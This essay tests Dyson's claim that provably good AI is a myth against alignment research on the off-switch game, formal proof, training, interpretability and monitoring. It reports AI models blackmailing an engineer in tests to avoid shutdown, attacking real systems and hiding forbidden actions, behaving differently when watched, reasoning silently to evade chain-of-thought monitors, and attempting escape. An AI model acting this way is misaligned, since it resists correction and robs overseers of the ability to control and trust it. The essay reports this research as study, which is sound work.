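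## How alignment researchers' methods answer Dyson

Dyson wrote in *The Third Law* that "provably 'good' AI is a myth." The essay also appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a way to build what he calls "provably beneficial" AI, roughly the kind Dyson was dismissing. Dyson doesn't say whether he had Russell in mind.

Russell began with Wiener's worry that people may ask a machine for the wrong thing. He proposed that engineers build machines to aim at whatever people want instead of at fixed goals. Such a machine would start out uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. If someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine is about to do something they don't want.

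### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, turns this idea into a small mathematical model. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

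Suppose that, as far as the robot can tell, the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the robot waits, a well-informed person will allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does better by waiting, and the veto is worth the difference of 4. This gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a programmed rule against touching it. The reason comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If it were sure the action was good, acting and waiting would both be worth 10.

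This proof shows that an intelligent machine need not resist control. But it assumes that the person judges correctly, that waiting does no harm, that the person has all the relevant information the robot has, and that the robot's only goal is to do what the person wants.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks an action is probably good will wait only for someone who errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong. A robot that is 98% sure an action is good will wait only for someone who errs less than 2% of the time. So the more a machine learns, the less reason it has to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, calls a version of this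 "the problem of fully updated deference".

Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot would do for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and called the particular patterns in the original paper "typically not realistic". Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot could lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if a programmer misdescribed what people might want. People would need the switch in that case because the robot would be confident but wrong.

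*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, dropped the assumption that the person knows as much as the robot. Without that assumption, even a robot that has the same goals as a perfectly rational person will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. For example, a robot may have read a file showing that an alarming step is safe. If it can't show the person the file and expects a veto, it serves the person better by going ahead.

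The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the robot has the same goal as the person. Engineers know how to train a neural network to score well on some measure, but not how to ensure it ends up with a particular goal. "The Off-Switch Game" describes how a machine with the right goal would behave but not how to build one, so Dyson's doubts about proof are still justified on that point.

### Proof without understanding

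Dyson argues that because nobody can understand an intelligent system, nobody can prove it good. But people can prove things they don't understand, as a mathematical result from November 2026 shows.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had understood the proof at that point, as KIberblick reported in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

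A proof checker can be simple because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't have to find the proof or understand its overall strategy. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 modules of the proof had passed, and that one independently written checker checked them all in under 28 minutes. Readers can accept the proof without trusting Claude or Alpöge, but they have to trust the checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, and be sure that it proves the right statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement, and two separate tools confirmed that it was the one Alpöge had proved.

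So a simple verifier can certify something far more complex than itself, which also counts against Dyson's version of Ashby's law. If an AI's makers could state exactly what they wanted, and the AI supplied a proof that its work met that description, they could check the proof without understanding the AI.

Researchers have trouble stating exactly what they want to prove. Nobody can write down "does what its owners intend" as precisely as mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis, which fits in a few lines and has an agreed meaning. A flawless proof of a slightly wrong statement would bring back Wiener's original problem. Any proof would also need an accurate mathematical description of the world in which the AI acts.

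Proof is more useful for the parts of a system that people can describe exactly. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware works. Engineers could use such software to keep an AI from reading files it has no permission to read. The proof would cover the software that restricts the AI rather than the AI itself, but it would give people more than faith to rely on.

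### Training

For the AI system itself, researchers rely mostly on training and testing. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behavior out of older Claude models.

Researchers first showed a model about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

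They then tried examples less like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice but was not tempted itself. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the largest set of refusals, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader check of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't written to be about blackmail.

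These results count against Dyson's claim that nobody can steer such systems. The researchers changed how a model behaved in situations unlike its training, even though they didn't fully understand how it worked. But the results support him on understanding and proof, because Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work and can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they haven't tested.

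They also give an example of a misleadingly good score. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero. But in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than later models did.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AIs had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* shows that good behavior can carry over to new situations and Lindsey reports that it often doesn't. Lindsey's account is evidence for Dyson's argument, because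 people most need to be able to steer AIs in unfamiliar situations, where steering that works only in familiar ones would fail.

### Reading neural networks

Interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute, has recently challenged Dyson's third law. Researchers had long thought that a network's individual units, called neurons, mixed unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 OpenAI project, researchers could make sense of only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined.

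Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative signals separately and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things grew outward from one idea. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

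In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they used neurons to steer models about as well as existing trained methods, and to help an auditor find behaviors hidden in a model. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who only asked the model questions might have thought it was gone.

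This is a problem for the third law, whose best support was that nobody could make sense of such networks. But it doesn't refute the law, because people can understand every part of a system and still not understand the whole. An auditor could learn the job of every employee at a bank without being able to predict which loans it will make. The networks are also getting larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, or fragment of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did, but about twenty times as many neurons in total.

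Lindsey's team at Anthropic once aimed to understand networks completely. Over the past year it has moved toward work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behavior and detecting a model's unstated plans. Lindsey attributes the change, which Dyson might see as a retreat, to the urgency of present problems, not to a discovery that full understanding is impossible. The new work doesn't need full understanding, just as a doctor can find a tumor on a scan without knowing how the brain thinks.

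### Monitoring

Developers also monitor AIs while they work. Typically a second AI reads the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans, and can block a harmful action. The evidence on monitoring is the most favorable to Dyson. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

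One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) linked the ability to reason silently to how well a model predicts text. Since developers are always trying to improve prediction, the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write.

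At the 2019 Edge meeting, Dyson said that the real test of an intelligent machine was whether it was "intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence". This doesn't work as a test, because an object with no intelligence would also pass, but later evidence supports it as a warning. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Monitoring still catches a lot, including nearly all the escape attempts from a simulated enclosure that required the most complicated steps. But AISI sees no sign that monitoring will become easier by itself, and in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) it concedes that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended.

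### Other doubters and what they recommend

Some alignment researchers are also worried about future machines. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, posted as evhub) that he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains "very worried" about future ones.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic than that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they agree with Dyson that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it, but their argument doesn't depend on analog computing or a contest between humans and nature. They think training selects for useful behavior without determining what a system will want once it has new options. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply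 almost none. A superhuman AI whose wants had drifted similarly could defeat any attempt to correct it, so people might not get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to align AI, but they don't consider it impossible in principle, whereas Dyson's word "myth" suggests that it is.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is closer to Dyson's view. He argues that people can't fully explain, predict or verify a system smarter than they are, and concludes that they can't fully control one either. He argues in part that any verifier would itself need to be verified, and so would the one that checked it. The Lean proof shows that this regress can be manageable in practice, because several simple, independent checkers are unlikely to share the same mistake. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger where nobody can say exactly what to check.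 He also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build such a system, which is reasonable given the dangers they themselves describe.

These writers differ from Dyson most over what to do, because he offers no research program. He comes closest in *The Third Law*, where he complains that people are so preoccupied with how intelligent machines might become that they neglect "self-reproduction, communication, and control". This is sensible advice about what to watch, and a developer could follow it by testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer. But Dyson doesn't suggest any tests or say what to do if a model fails one.

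Most alignment researchers look for partial assurance that they can test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, in other models. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not trained for, and they beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Dyson could point out that machines were now correcting machines. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults that existing tests could measure so that they wouldn't have to rely on a person's possibly mistaken judgment of whether a method had worked. They don't have that protection for faults that nobody can measure.

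Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing superhuman AI, and Yampolskiy wants people to build narrow tools instead of general superintelligence. Competition makes either policy hard to achieve, and both assume that somebody could stop the development. Dyson doubts this. At the Edge meeting he said of the new analog systems that "nobody's organizing it; it's just happening." That may be true of traffic on a network of phones, but a small number of companies train the most capable AI models on purpose, in very large data centers that governments can find.
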